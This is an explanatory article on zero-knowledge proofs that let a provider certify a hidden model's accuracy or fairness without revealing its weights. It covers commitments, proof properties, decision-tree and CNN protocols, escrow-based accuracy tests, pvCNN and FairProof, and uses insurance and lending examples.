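# Zero-knowledge audits of model accuracy and fairness without revealing weights

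## What an audit of a hidden model must establish

In a zero-knowledge audit, a company proves something about a confidential machine-learning model to an outsider who never sees the model. The company might prove that the model decides 95 per cent of a set of test cases correctly, or that it approves men and women at nearly equal rates. The central tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. Its use in machine learning is much more recent. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 representative studies from 2017 to 2025.

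Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims, and a regulator wants to know how often the model gets them wrong. The insurer refuses to hand the model over, citing privacy and business competition. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its running example.

A similar dispute is before a federal court in Minnesota. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a tool that forecasts the care a patient will need after leaving hospital, to deny coverage, although its policy documents said clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. The company denies that the tool replaced physicians. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) offered documents on how the company used nH Predict but objected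 to producing the data, rules and source code as irrelevant and burdensome. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required documents on how the tool works and what its designers intended, but not the data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs will have to argue about the model without having its code. The judge based this limit on relevance to a contract claim, not on trade secrecy.

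Insurance regulators may soon act as auditors. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has drafted a tool for examining insurers' AI systems, and its working group has discussed confidentiality protections. According to McGinnis Law's *The Silent Line*, the tool's pilot runs in twelve states from March to September 2026 and covers model validation and bias testing.

An audit has three parties. The provider, here the insurer, owns the model and wants to keep its weights and training data private. The auditor fears that the provider will report a false score, or present a well-behaved model and then run a different one. The auditor may also want to keep its test cases secret, since they lose much of their value once a provider has studied them. The customer, whose claim the model will judge, wants to keep their medical records private and fears a wrongful denial. Luck and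 colleagues assume that the provider may cheat in any way, while the auditor follows the rules but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages.

### Commitments

The provider begins by fixing the model. It computes a short string from the weights, called a commitment, and gives that string to the auditor. A sealed envelope is the usual comparison: nobody can read the contents from outside, and the sender can't change them after handing the envelope over. Cryptographers call these two properties hiding and binding. In notation,

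$$c = \mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho),$$

where $h$ is the model, $\rho$ is a random string that the provider keeps secret, and $c$ is the commitment. To open $c$ is to produce an $h$ and a $\rho$ that give $c$ again.

Binding means that no efficient algorithm can find two different models $h \neq h'$, with random strings $\rho$ and $\rho'$, such that $\mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho) = \mathrm{Commit}(h';\rho')$, except with negligible probability. Hiding is defined by a guessing game in which an adversary names two models and receives a commitment to one of them, picked by a coin toss. The commitment is hiding if no efficient adversary can identify the committed model correctly noticeably more than half the time.

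One simple way to construct a commitment is to append $\rho$ to the weights and apply a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The sender ordinarily opens the commitment at the end, but in an audit the provider never opens it and instead proves that it could.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Every zero-knowledge proof has a public statement $z$ and a private witness $w$, which is evidence that the statement is true. The provider $P$ and the auditor $V$ agree beforehand on a relation $R$, an exact test of whether $w$ is good evidence for $z$. The provider then convinces the auditor that it knows a $w$ with $(z,w) \in R$, without revealing $w$. We write $\langle P(w), V\rangle(z) = 1$ when the auditor accepts the proof. The proof must have three properties.

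Completeness protects an honest provider. If $(z,w) \in R$ and both sides follow the protocol, the auditor accepts: $\Pr[\langle P(w),V\rangle(z)=1]=1$.

Soundness protects the auditor because a cheating provider can get a false statement accepted only with tiny probability. Audits need a somewhat stronger version, knowledge soundness. If a provider, honest or not, convinces the auditor with probability $p$, there must be an algorithm, called the extractor, that can recover a valid witness from that provider's program with probability at least $p - \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a very small error. Audits need this because a commitment is far shorter than a model, so many different models may share the same commitment $c$. The auditor therefore needs to know that the provider has a good model that opens $c$, not just that one exists.

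Zero knowledge protects the provider. Its definition uses a simulator, an algorithm that takes only the public statement as input and produces a fake record of the conversation between provider and auditor. If no efficient observer can tell the fake record from a real one, the auditor learned nothing from the real conversation except that the statement is true, because the auditor could have produced such a record alone.

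Engineers usually build such a proof by writing the relation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications over a finite set of numbers. Peng and colleagues describe three algorithms that work on the circuit. The first generates two public keys, one for proving and one for verifying. The second takes the proving key, the statement and the witness, and outputs a proof $\pi$. The third takes the verification key, the statement and $\pi$, and outputs accept or reject without using the witness. Verifying usually takes much less computation than proving, so the provider does most of the computation in an audit. Enclaves and secure multi-party computation can also keep a model private, but Peng and colleagues rate their capacity for verification as limited and that of zero-knowledge proofs as strong.

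### The audit statement

With these two tools the provider can prove a sentence of the following form: "I know weights $h$ that open commitment $c$, and $f(h,S)=1$ on audit set $S$." The audit set is a list of test cases, normally with correct answers attached, and $f$ is a yes-or-no test of the model's performance on them. In the notation above,

$$z = (c,S), \qquad w = (h,\rho), \qquad (z,w)\in R \iff \mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho)=c \ \text{ and } \ f(h,S)=1.$$

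Luck and colleagues use a slightly wider version to describe a broad class of earlier systems, in which the provider also commits to its training data and $f$ may take those data as a further input. The audit can then test whether $h$ is exactly what a declared training procedure produces from the committed data. An accuracy audit doesn't need the training data.

The form is very general. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider first commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on those data. Auditors can later request any function of the data or weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the same form to large language models, with a claimed numerical score $v$ on public evaluation text in place of a pass mark. Soundness there means that the provider cannot substitute other weights, change the declared architecture or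 claim a score that the committed weights do not reach. The architecture is public, and only the weights and the intermediate results of the computation stay hidden.

### Scores that the test can check

Let $S$ contain $n$ cases $(x,y)$, where $x$ describes a claim and $y$ is the correct answer, 1 for a valid claim and 0 for an invalid one. The model outputs $h(x)=1$ to approve and $h(x)=0$ to deny. The error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong:

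$$\hat\ell_S(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y].$$

Accuracy is one minus this number. The test for accuracy is $f(h,S)=1$ exactly when $\hat\ell_S(h)\le t$, for a public limit $t$.

Fairness measures compare people across a protected attribute $a$, such as sex, which splits $S$ into groups $S_0$ and $S_1$ of sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$. The demographic parity gap is the difference between their approval rates:

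$$\Delta_{\mathrm{dp}}(h,S)=\left|\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{x\in S_0}h(x)-\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{x\in S_1}h(x)\right|.$$

The auditor again sets a limit, and the model passes if the gap is no larger. The formula omits the correct answers $y$, so the auditor can use it when nobody knows them. This omission is also the main complaint against the measure, because a gap may reflect a real difference in how many valid claims each group files.

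Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed an alternative in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equalized odds requires that

$$\Pr[h(x)=1\mid a=0,\,y]=\Pr[h(x)=1\mid a=1,\,y]\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

For $y=1$ this equalizes the true-positive rates, the share of valid claims that the model approves. For $y=0$ it equalizes the false-positive rates, the share of invalid claims that the model approves. Equal opportunity, a relaxed version, requires only equal true-positive rates. The rates will rarely match exactly on a finite audit set, so an auditor would set a tolerance for each difference. The auditor also needs correct answers that both sides trust, which can be hard to obtain for denied claims.

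*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) describes two more measures. Equality of accuracy requires the same error rate in each group. Predictive value parity requires that an approval be equally likely to be correct in each group, $\Pr[y=1\mid h(x)=1,a=0]=\Pr[y=1\mid h(x)=1,a=1]$, and likewise for denials.

All of these are averages over groups, and a model can satisfy them while treating two near-identical people differently. Individual fairness rules that out. It requires

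$$h(x)=h(x')\quad\text{whenever } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two people are and leaves the protected attribute out of account. With $\varepsilon=0$ the condition covers only people who differ in nothing but that attribute. Somebody has to choose $d$, which amounts to deciding who counts as similar. The condition also covers pairs of people who may appear in no audit set, so scoring a list of test cases can find violations but can't rule them out.

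*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) points out that when the groups differ in their true share of valid claims, a perfectly accurate model satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity. In that case, the only models that satisfy both measures approve valid and invalid claims at the same rate, which makes them useless. Someone must therefore choose which measure to use before the proof begins, and cryptography cannot help with that choice.

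### A worked example with ten applicants

A lender approves anyone whose credit score is at least $T$. The auditor knows that the rule has this form but doesn't know that $T$, the model's only parameter, is 620. The auditor brings data on ten past borrowers with known repayment records, five from group A and five from group B.

| Applicant | Group | Score | Repaid | Decision at the hidden threshold |
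|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 540 | no | decline |
| 2 | A | 590 | no | decline |
| 3 | A | 630 | yes | approve |
| 4 | A | 680 | yes | approve |
| 5 | A | 720 | yes | approve |
| 6 | B | 560 | no | decline |
| 7 | B | 600 | yes | decline |
| 8 | B | 610 | no | decline |
| 9 | B | 650 | yes | approve |
| 10 | B | 700 | yes | approve |

The lender draws a long random string $\rho$, computes $c$ as the hash of 620 followed by $\rho$, and sends $c$ to the auditor as a commitment. Without $\rho$, the auditor could find the threshold by hashing all 551 whole numbers on the credit score scale, from 300 to 850, and looking for the one that matches $c$.

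The lender then proves the statement "I know $T$ and $\rho$ that open $c$, and the rule with threshold $T$ errs on at most one of these ten applicants." The circuit takes $T$ and $\rho$ as private inputs, recomputes the hash and compares it with $c$, applies the rule to the ten applicants, counts the mismatches with the repayment column and checks that the count is at most one. Here the count is one, since applicant 7 repaid and the rule declines her, so the proof succeeds. A lender with $T=700$, which errs on four applicants, could not prove the statement. Binding stops it from claiming a different threshold for the same $c$, and soundness stops it from passing off four errors as one.

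Because the ten rows are public, the auditor can try every threshold and see which would pass. Only 591 to 600 and 611 to 630 do, so the audit narrows 551 possibilities to 30. This is consistent with zero knowledge, because the narrowing follows from the truth of the statement and the proof reveals nothing more. The auditor still doesn't know $T$ or which of the two ranges contains it. The auditor also doesn't know whom the rule misjudged, because that depends on the range. In the lower range, the error is applicant 8, whom the rule would approve but who defaulted.

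Suppose the lender also proves that the demographic parity gap is at most 0.2. At 620 the rule approves three of five applicants in group A and two of five in group B, so the gap is 0.2 and the statement is true. In the lower range it would approve three of five in A and four of five in B, which is the same gap in the opposite direction. The auditor therefore learns nothing new about $T$ and cannot tell which group has the higher approval rate.

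An auditor could distinguish the two ranges by asking about equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. At 620 the rule approves all three good borrowers in group A but only two of the three in group B, while in the lower range it approves all three in both groups. Full equalized odds fails in both ranges, because even in the lower one the rule approves a defaulter in group B and none in group A. If the auditor asked for a proof of equal opportunity, the lender could not supply one, and admitting this would reveal that $T$ is between 611 and 630. An auditor could infer much less about a network with millions of weights, but each further question may still disclose a little more.

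### The links in a full audit

A customer can rely on an audit only if it used the right model and the right data, performed the right computation, and reported the right score, and if the same model stays in use afterwards. The proof secures some of these conditions, and people must ensure the others.

A zero-knowledge proof is most effective at verifying the model and the computation. Binding and soundness together ensure that the provider scored the committed weights and did the arithmetic correctly. Somebody must also check that the circuit expresses what the parties agreed on in words. This step is easy to overlook, but without it a valid proof may be about the wrong circuit and fail to establish what the parties wanted to verify.

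Whether the audit proves the right score depends on the choice of $f$. An insurer that denies every claim has a demographic parity gap of zero and meets equalized odds, since both groups have true-positive and false-positive rates of zero. Because the insurer could rigorously prove both results, an auditor who cares about wrongful denials must include a limit on errors in the same statement.

Securing the right data is harder. The proof ties the score to a particular $S$, but it does not show that $S$ resembles the claims the model will meet, that the answers in $S$ are correct, or that the provider committed to the model before seeing $S$. The UnitedHealth case shows how much the choice of cases matters. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) traces the widely repeated "90% error rate" of nH Predict to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed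 denials were overturned and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If the second figure is a share of denied patients, appeals exposed errors in about 0.18 per cent of denials. An audit set of appealed denials would then support a valid proof of a 90 per cent error rate, even though the rate among all denials could be almost anything.

A certificate for $c$ is no use to a customer if the insurer then runs a different model, so the insurer must also supply a proof of inference with each decision. The customer sends an input $x$ and receives an answer $\hat y$ together with a proof that $\hat y=h(x)$ for the same $h$ that opens $c$. This shows that the audited model produced the customer's answer.

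Even then, the proof covers only the model's output, which may not be the final decision. UnitedHealth Group says that care coordinators at its subsidiary naviHealth may approve care but only a physician may deny it, after an individual review. Potter cites internal documents that set a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. A proof of inference could establish that a projection of 19 days, for example, came from the certified model, but an auditor would need witnesses and documents to establish how free the physician was to depart from it.

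## Decision trees and image classifiers proved accurate on a test set

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, where each result determines the next test and the last determines the decision. Its owner therefore has many thresholds to hide, while the lender in the ten-applicant example had only one. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020), Jiaheng Zhang, Zhiyong Fang, Yupeng Zhang and Dawn Song showed how the owner of a hidden tree can prove its accuracy on an audit set. The blogger thogiti explains the protocol piece by piece in *Paper Review*.

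### Committing to a tree and proving one prediction

Each internal node of the tree holds the attribute it tests, a threshold, and pointers to its left and right children. Each leaf holds a class, such as "approve" or "decline". If the root tests credit scores against 620, an applicant with a score of 600 goes left and one with 650 goes right. The left node might then test income.

The provider could commit to the tree by hashing all of it as one file, but every later proof would then have to recompute that hash over the whole tree. Zhang and colleagues hash it from the leaves upwards instead. The hash of a node $v$ takes in the node's own contents and the hashes of its two children, and the provider mixes a random string $\rho$ into the last step:

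$$H_v=\mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{att}_v,\mathrm{thr}_v,H_{\mathrm{left}},H_{\mathrm{right}}),\qquad c=\mathrm{Hash}(H_{\mathrm{root}},\rho).$$

Changing any threshold in the tree changes $c$. To show that a path belongs to the committed tree, the provider needs only the nodes on that path and the hashes of their siblings. Anyone with these values can recompute the hashes up to the root and compare the result with $c$. For a tree of height $h$, this takes about $h$ hashes.

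Handing over a path would reveal part of the model, so the provider does this check inside a zero-knowledge proof. The applicant's attributes, the commitment and the prediction are public, while the path, the sibling hashes and $\rho$ are private. The circuit recomputes the hashes. At each node, it also compares the applicant's value with the threshold and confirms that the next node is the correct child. At the leaf, it checks that the class matches the announced prediction.

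There is a complication. A circuit's wiring is fixed in advance, but which attribute a node tests is secret, so the circuit can't simply be wired to read, say, attribute 7 at the third node. The provider therefore supplies a second, private copy of the applicant's attributes, rearranged into the order in which the path uses them. The circuit must confirm that this copy contains the same attributes and values as the public list. A standard way is to fold each attribute's index and value into one number, which gives two lists $p_1,\dots,p_d$ and $q_1,\dots,q_d$, and to test whether

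$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}(p_i-s)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}(q_i-s)$$

at a random point $s$ that the provider could not predict when it fixed the lists. If the lists differ in more than order, the two products agree at no more than $d$ of an enormous number of possible points.

Excluding the hashes, the work for one prediction grows with $d+h$, the number of attributes plus the height of the tree. The auditor learns the height or an upper limit on it. The parties can save some work by fitting the circuit to the length of each applicant's path, but this reveals the lengths.

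### Proving accuracy on 5,000 cases

The provider could prove accuracy by repeating the single-prediction proof for every case and counting the correct answers, but this would waste most of the computation on rehashing the same nodes. In the largest test that thogiti describes, the tree has 23 levels and the audit set has 5,000 cases, so the circuit would compute up to 115,000 hashes.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by feeding the whole tree into the circuit as private input. The circuit hashes each of the tree's 1,029 nodes once, compares the result with the commitment, and then checks that the nodes on each of the 5,000 paths come from the hashed tree. The number of hashes stays the same however many cases the auditor tests. Hashing only the nodes the tree actually has saves work when the tree is lopsided, since a full tree with 23 levels would have more than eight million nodes.

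The rest of the work still grows with the audit set. Each case has 54 attributes and a path of up to 23 nodes, so the circuit processes up to 77 items per case, or up to 385,000 for the whole set. Each item requires several operations. Finally, the circuit compares each predicted class with the correct label and counts the matches.

The provider took 250 seconds to generate this proof, which was 287 kilobytes long and took the auditor 15.6 seconds to verify. Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *Researchers develop new protocols to validate integrity of machine learning models* (2021) gave the proving time as under 300 seconds and noted that the method worked only for decision trees.

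In *Lookup Arguments*, Campanelli, Faonio and colleagues later found a way to prove predictions with an amount of work that does not depend on the size of the tree. They give each leaf a row in a table, which lists the leaf's class and a lower and an upper limit for every attribute. To prove a prediction, the provider shows that a hidden row comes from the committed table and that the applicant's attributes fall within its limits. Proofs shrink to a few kilobytes. By the team's estimates, proving is almost ten times faster than in the 2020 protocol and verification about a hundred times faster. However, committing to the tree takes longer, and the older protocol has the advantage of probably withstanding quantum computers.

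Campanelli and colleagues also tightened the security model. Zhang and colleagues let a provider choose any tree but assume that it computes the commitment honestly, even though it is the party under audit. In the table design, a dishonest provider could enter the same leaf twice, once as "approve" and once as "decline", and later prove whichever answer suited it. Campanelli and colleagues therefore require a one-time proof that the table encodes a genuine tree. They believe the 2020 accuracy protocol would also meet their stricter standard, because it already checks the entire tree.

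### zkCNN

Accuracy is harder to prove for image classifiers than for decision trees. A convolutional neural network slides small grids of weights over a picture, multiplies and adds at each position, and passes the results through many more layers. It uses practically all its weights for every image, while the 1,029-node tree uses at most 23 nodes for one applicant.

*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) made such proofs feasible for a fairly large network. It uses the sumcheck protocol, in which an auditor verifies a claimed sum of very many terms by asking a short series of random questions, without adding up the terms. Its version of the protocol is specialised for convolutions. The extra work of proving a convolution grows more slowly than the work of computing it, which is possible because checking an answer can be easier than finding it.

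*zkCNN* tested its system on VGG16, a network with 16 layers and, in the version tested, 15 million parameters. Proving one prediction took 88.3 seconds, which the paper estimated was 1,264 times faster than an earlier system called vCNN. The proof was 341 kilobytes, and the auditor verified it in 59.3 milliseconds. On LeNet-5, a much smaller network, the system was 213 times faster than another earlier system, ZEN.

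*VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has since improved on these timings, proving a VGG-16 prediction in 12.6 seconds, 6.7 times faster than zkCNN. This takes only about ten times as long as running the network on an ordinary processor without a proof, whereas general-purpose systems typically take more than a thousand times as long.

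zkCNN can prove how a secret network scores on a public dataset, and Liu and colleagues scaled this to 20 images. Even if the network correctly labelled 20 images drawn at random, its true accuracy could be as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Repeating the single-image proof for 5,000 images would take about five days at zkCNN's speed and 17.5 hours at VerfCNN's. Batching would save some of this time, but the provider can share the work of the commitment across images more easily than the arithmetic, which it must repeat for each image.

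Luck and colleagues found a different kind of gap. zkCNN has a precise security definition for predictions but none for accuracy. The prediction definition requires that no provider be able to produce a commitment, an image, a prediction and an accepted proof when the committed network would give a different prediction. An accuracy proof may be mathematically sound, but without a definition it is unclear what it guarantees. It might cover only the listed images, or it might be meant to apply to new ones too. Luck and colleagues think the system could support the stronger guarantee if the auditor drew fresh images after the provider had committed.

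### Collateral for an accuracy test

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol that has that order built in. The auditor is a client who wants to buy a model or its predictions and insists on a minimum accuracy. Let $N$ be the number of labelled examples in the client's audit set, $E$ the cost of obtaining one example, $Z$ the cost of proving one prediction and $P$ the cost of running the model once without a proof. The protocol requires $E>Z>P$.

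1. The provider commits to its architecture and weights. The client commits to the audit set by publishing a hash of the examples.
2. Each side deposits $2NE$ plus a small fee with an escrow service, which holds the money and pays it out by fixed rules.
3. The client sends the audit set to the provider. The provider may continue or withdraw. If it withdraws, the client loses $NP$ of its deposit, which covers the cost of running the model.
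4. The provider sends the model's outputs on the audit set, with proofs that the committed weights produced them.
5. If the outputs reach the agreed accuracy, the client pays $2NZ$. Otherwise the provider loses $2NE$ to the client.

The client calculates the accuracy from the outputs, so it learns every individual prediction, whereas an accuracy proof would only have to disclose the total.

Soundness rules out a false score, but a provider that expected to fail could still stop replying before the test was finished. If it did, it would lose its deposit. A client could fill the audit set with wrong labels in the hope of collecting that money, but the provider can run its model on the examples first and withdraw if it would fail.

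A provider that is allowed to withdraw could enter test after test, collect the clients' data and the $NP$ payments, and complete only the tests it passed. Kang and colleagues address this with a large entry stake and a record of withdrawals. Clients can refuse any provider that has withdrawn from more than 1 per cent of its tests. To disguise one withdrawal, the provider would need to run 99 sham tests with an accomplice, each costing two fees. If the fee is $NP/99$, the shams cost $2NP$, twice what the withdrawal earned.

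In a fuller version, the provider picks a random subset of $N_1$ examples and sees only those before deciding whether to continue. If it continues, the client reveals the rest, and the provider forfeits the whole deposit if it then withdraws. The proofs cover only the examples that were hidden when the provider decided.

The entry stake is $1000N_1E$, so if the first subset held 100 examples at a dollar each, the provider would have to put up $100,000. The incentives work only if the sale is worth more than the stake and both sides care about money. A provider that wants to hurt a competitor may accept the loss, and the designers can only make this expensive. They calculate that with a larger fee, the provider would pay 99 times as much as its victim lost.

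These payments don't ensure that the audit set is a good one. The client chooses the examples, and a client colluding with the provider could run the test on easy pictures at the cost of two fees. The result is therefore useful mainly to the client who ran the test, since a regulator or later customer would have to trust that client's choice of examples. Luck and colleagues judge that Kang and colleagues got the core design right, because the provider commits before it sees the data, but they point out that the protocol gives no formal guarantee about accuracy beyond the audited examples.

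Kang and colleagues did calculate how many examples a client would need. If the examples are independent random draws from the cases that matter, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, gives

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the measured accuracy may overstate the true accuracy and $\delta$ is the chance that it overstates it by more. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, their estimates for a small image classifier were as follows.

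| Margin | Examples | Cost of proving and verifying |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 600 | $99.93 |
| 2.5 percentage points | 2,396 | $399.08 |
| 1 percentage point | 14,979 | $2,494.90 |

Each example costs about 17 cents, and halving the margin of error quadruples the total because it takes four times as many examples. Kang and colleagues compare these totals with the cost of a moderate-sized training dataset, about $85,000, and conclude that proving accuracy would add 0.1 to 2.9 per cent to that cost. That seems affordable for a medical or financial model if the classifier is small.

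The image classifiers were versions of MobileNet v2, a family of small networks designed for phones, tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The smallest version had the correct label among its top five predictions for 59.1 per cent of images, and each image took 163.2 seconds to prove. The most accurate version reached 79.2 per cent and took 2,457.5 seconds (41 minutes) per image. Neither time includes the hash that ties the proof to the committed weights, which roughly doubles the work. With the hash included, proving 600 images would take one machine more than two days even with the smallest version.

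Ordinary networks calculate with decimal fractions, which take a great deal of computation to handle in a circuit, so Kang and colleagues rounded the weights to 8-bit whole numbers and accepted a slight loss of accuracy. The proved score applies only to the rounded network and does not cover a provider that sells the unrounded one.

### pvCNN and test data that stay hidden

In the escrow protocol, the client eventually hands over its examples, which a hospital could hardly do with patients' scans. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which the model provider never sees the data. It is designed for an online marketplace for models, where the platform recruits several testers, each with a private audit set, and later buyers want to know how well a model did.

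The main tool is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and get an encrypted answer. A tester encrypts its images, and the provider runs the network on them without being able to see them. But this is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary calculation, and proofs about encrypted values also take more computation. Weng and colleagues therefore split the network in two. The provider keeps the first part, called PriorNet, and runs it on the encrypted images. A powerful outside server runs the second part, LaterNet, on PriorNet's decrypted outputs.

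Both sides give up some secrecy for this speed. The provider hands LaterNet to the server, so only PriorNet's weights stay private. The server might also reconstruct the testers' images from PriorNet's outputs. Weng and colleagues propose training PriorNet to make reconstruction harder, which is a sensible precaution but gives far less assurance than encryption. The testers would also have to trust the server not to pass the outputs to the provider.

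Zero-knowledge proofs then show that the provider and the server did their calculations correctly. Each layer has its own proof, and commitments tie the output of one layer to the input of the next, so nobody can swap the values in between. The proofs for different testers can be combined into one. A buyer checks the combined proof, or relies on the platform's published record of the check, without contacting the testers or the provider.

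Convolutions take up most of the proving time. Weng and colleagues rewrote a batch of them as one large matrix multiplication. For the matrix multiplication alone, proving was 13.9 times faster and the initial setup 17.6 times faster than with the older type of circuit. Kang and colleagues scaled up pvCNN's published timings and estimated that a network comparable to their smallest MobileNet would take at least 31,011 seconds per image, more than eight and a half hours.

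### Public, revealed later or never revealed

These systems treat the audit set in three ways. When it is public, anyone can inspect the cases, dispute a label or run the same test on a rival model. But a provider that knows the cases in advance can build a model that passes them and fails on new ones. Luck and colleagues note that the 2020 tree protocol and zkCNN were both meant for public datasets. Neither proof requires a public dataset, and an auditor could use either with data drawn after the commitment.

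If the auditor commits to the set and reveals it later, as in the escrow protocol, the provider must finalize its model before seeing the cases, and the auditor can't substitute harder ones afterwards. If the auditor publishes the labels, outsiders can inspect them too. But the auditor needs new cases for each audit, because the provider may train its next model on the revealed ones. Luck and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by either hiding the data during the test with secure multi-party computation or auditing continuously on real users' queries.

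A test set that the provider never sees protects the people in the data and can be used for more than one model. However, working on encrypted data requires heavy computation, and neither the provider nor the buyer can inspect the cases. If a tester mislabelled a tenth of its images, pvCNN would still produce a valid proof, and the provider could not find out which of the model's apparent errors came from wrong labels.

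## Fairness certificates computed from the weights in FairProof and FairZK

An accuracy proof needs an audit set, so its value depends on who picked the cases. In principle, a fairness proof can do without one, because the weights determine the model's decision for every possible applicant. FairProof and FairZK therefore have the provider compute a fairness figure from the weights and prove in zero knowledge that the figure is correct. The figure concerns one applicant in FairProof and the gap between two groups in FairZK.

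### FairProof and the distance to a different decision

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, measure individual fairness at a single applicant $x^*$. Their local individual fairness parameter is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which

$$h(x)=h(x^*)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } d(x,x^*)\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $d$ is the Euclidean distance over the unprotected features. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ on standardised features, an applicant knows that she would get the same decision if her sex were different and her other features shifted by a combined distance of half a standard deviation.

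For a linear rule, $\varepsilon$ takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a lender approves anyone with $3x_1+4x_2\ge 0$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, both in standard deviations from the average. The decision changes along a straight line, and an applicant's distance from that line is

$$\frac{|3x_1+4x_2|}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}}=\frac{|3x_1+4x_2|}{5}.$$

An applicant at $(1,\,0.5)$ scores 5 points and is 1 unit from the line, so her certificate reads 1.

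Now suppose the lender deducts 2 points from everyone in group B, and she belongs to group A. An otherwise identical applicant in group B would score 3 points and be 0.6 from the line. The certificate has to hold whichever group she is in, so it drops to 0.6. For any model, FairProof fixes the protected attributes at each possible combination of values, finds the distance to a different decision in each case, and reports the smallest distance.

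A neural network's decision boundary is made of straight pieces rather than one straight line. FairProof handles fully connected networks with ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. For all applicants who switch on the same neurons, the network applies the same linear rule. These applicants fill a flat-sided region called a polytope, and the polytopes tile the input space. Crossing a shared side, or facet, between two polytopes switches exactly one neuron.

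FairProof finds the nearest point where the decision changes by adapting GeoCert, a search method that Matt Jordan, Justin Lewis and Alexandros Dimakis published in 2019. The search starts in the applicant's region and lists its facets by distance. It takes the nearest facet and checks whether the decision changes there. If it does, the search returns that distance. Otherwise, the search crosses into the neighbouring region, adds its facets to the list and again takes the nearest.

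GeoCert computes the exact distance to each facet by solving a small optimisation problem, but proving that computation would be very slow. FairProof instead measures the distance to the infinite flat surface that contains the facet. If that surface is $a\cdot x=b$, the distance is $|b-a\cdot x^*|/\lVert a\rVert$, which takes only simple arithmetic. The surface extends beyond the facet, so it may be closer to the applicant than the facet is. The reported $\varepsilon$ can therefore be too low but never too high, which means the certificate may understate how fair a decision is.

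### What the provider proves

Before launch, the provider commits to the weights and publishes the commitment. It also works out a sample point inside every region and on every facet, which makes later checks easier. For each applicant it then runs the search privately and proves five things about it:

1. The search began in the region that contains the applicant, and that region belongs to the committed network.
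2. The distances to the facets are correct.
3. Each new region shares the facet that the search crossed and differs from the previous region in exactly one neuron.
4. The decision changes at the last facet and at none of the earlier ones.
5. At every step, the search took the nearest facet left on the list.

Two short proofs complete the certificate. One shows that the provider reported the smallest distance over all values of the protected attributes, and the other is a proof of inference for the decision.

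Most of the efficiency gain comes from checking results instead of recomputing them. The proof covers only the regions that the search visited, although the total number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The circuit checks that the chosen distance is no larger than the others, which is easier than sorting the list of facets. To test whether the decision changes at a facet, the circuit checks whether the network's competing outputs are equal at the stored sample point.

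The customer receives the decision, the value of $\varepsilon$ and the proof, and checks them against the public commitment, which is the same for everyone. Apart from the decision and $\varepsilon$, the proof reveals only how many facets the search visited. The model's architecture is already public.

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three standard datasets, using one core of a desktop processor and averaging over 100 applicants:

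| Dataset | Protected attribute | Neurons in the two hidden layers | Facets visited | Proving time per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | foreign worker | 2 and 4 | 13 | 1.17 min |
| German Credit | foreign worker | 4 and 2 | 40 | 4.90 min |
| Default Credit | gender | 2 and 4 | 25 | 2.08 min |
| Default Credit | gender | 4 and 2 | 28 | 3.52 min |
| Adult (income) | gender | 4 and 2 | 41 | 3.94 min |
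| Adult (income) | gender | 8 and 2 | 38 | 3.94 min |

These times exclude 0.67 to 3.61 minutes of proving that the provider can do in advance. Customers can verify a proof in seconds, and the proof for the fastest German Credit network is only 43.5 kilobytes. The networks are tiny, however. Ten hidden neurons allow at most 1,024 on-off patterns, while 100 would allow about $10^{30}$. Yadav and colleagues suggest certifying only the final layers of very large models, but leave this to future work.

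### How much one certificate tells an applicant

A low $\varepsilon$ doesn't necessarily mean the model is unfair. Under the lender's original rule, which doesn't depend on group, an applicant at $(0.2,\,0.1)$ scores 1 point and gets a certificate of only 0.2 because she is close to the cut-off. Any rule that approves some people and declines others has borderline cases.

This also complicates the main experiment on whether the certificates work. Yadav and colleagues trained some networks with regularisation, which discourages large weights, and others without it. They treated the regularised networks as fairer because earlier research had linked overfitting to unfairness. These networks did have higher values of $\varepsilon$. But regularisation also tends to make a network less sensitive to small changes of any kind, so the higher values might have little to do with gender or foreign-worker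 status.

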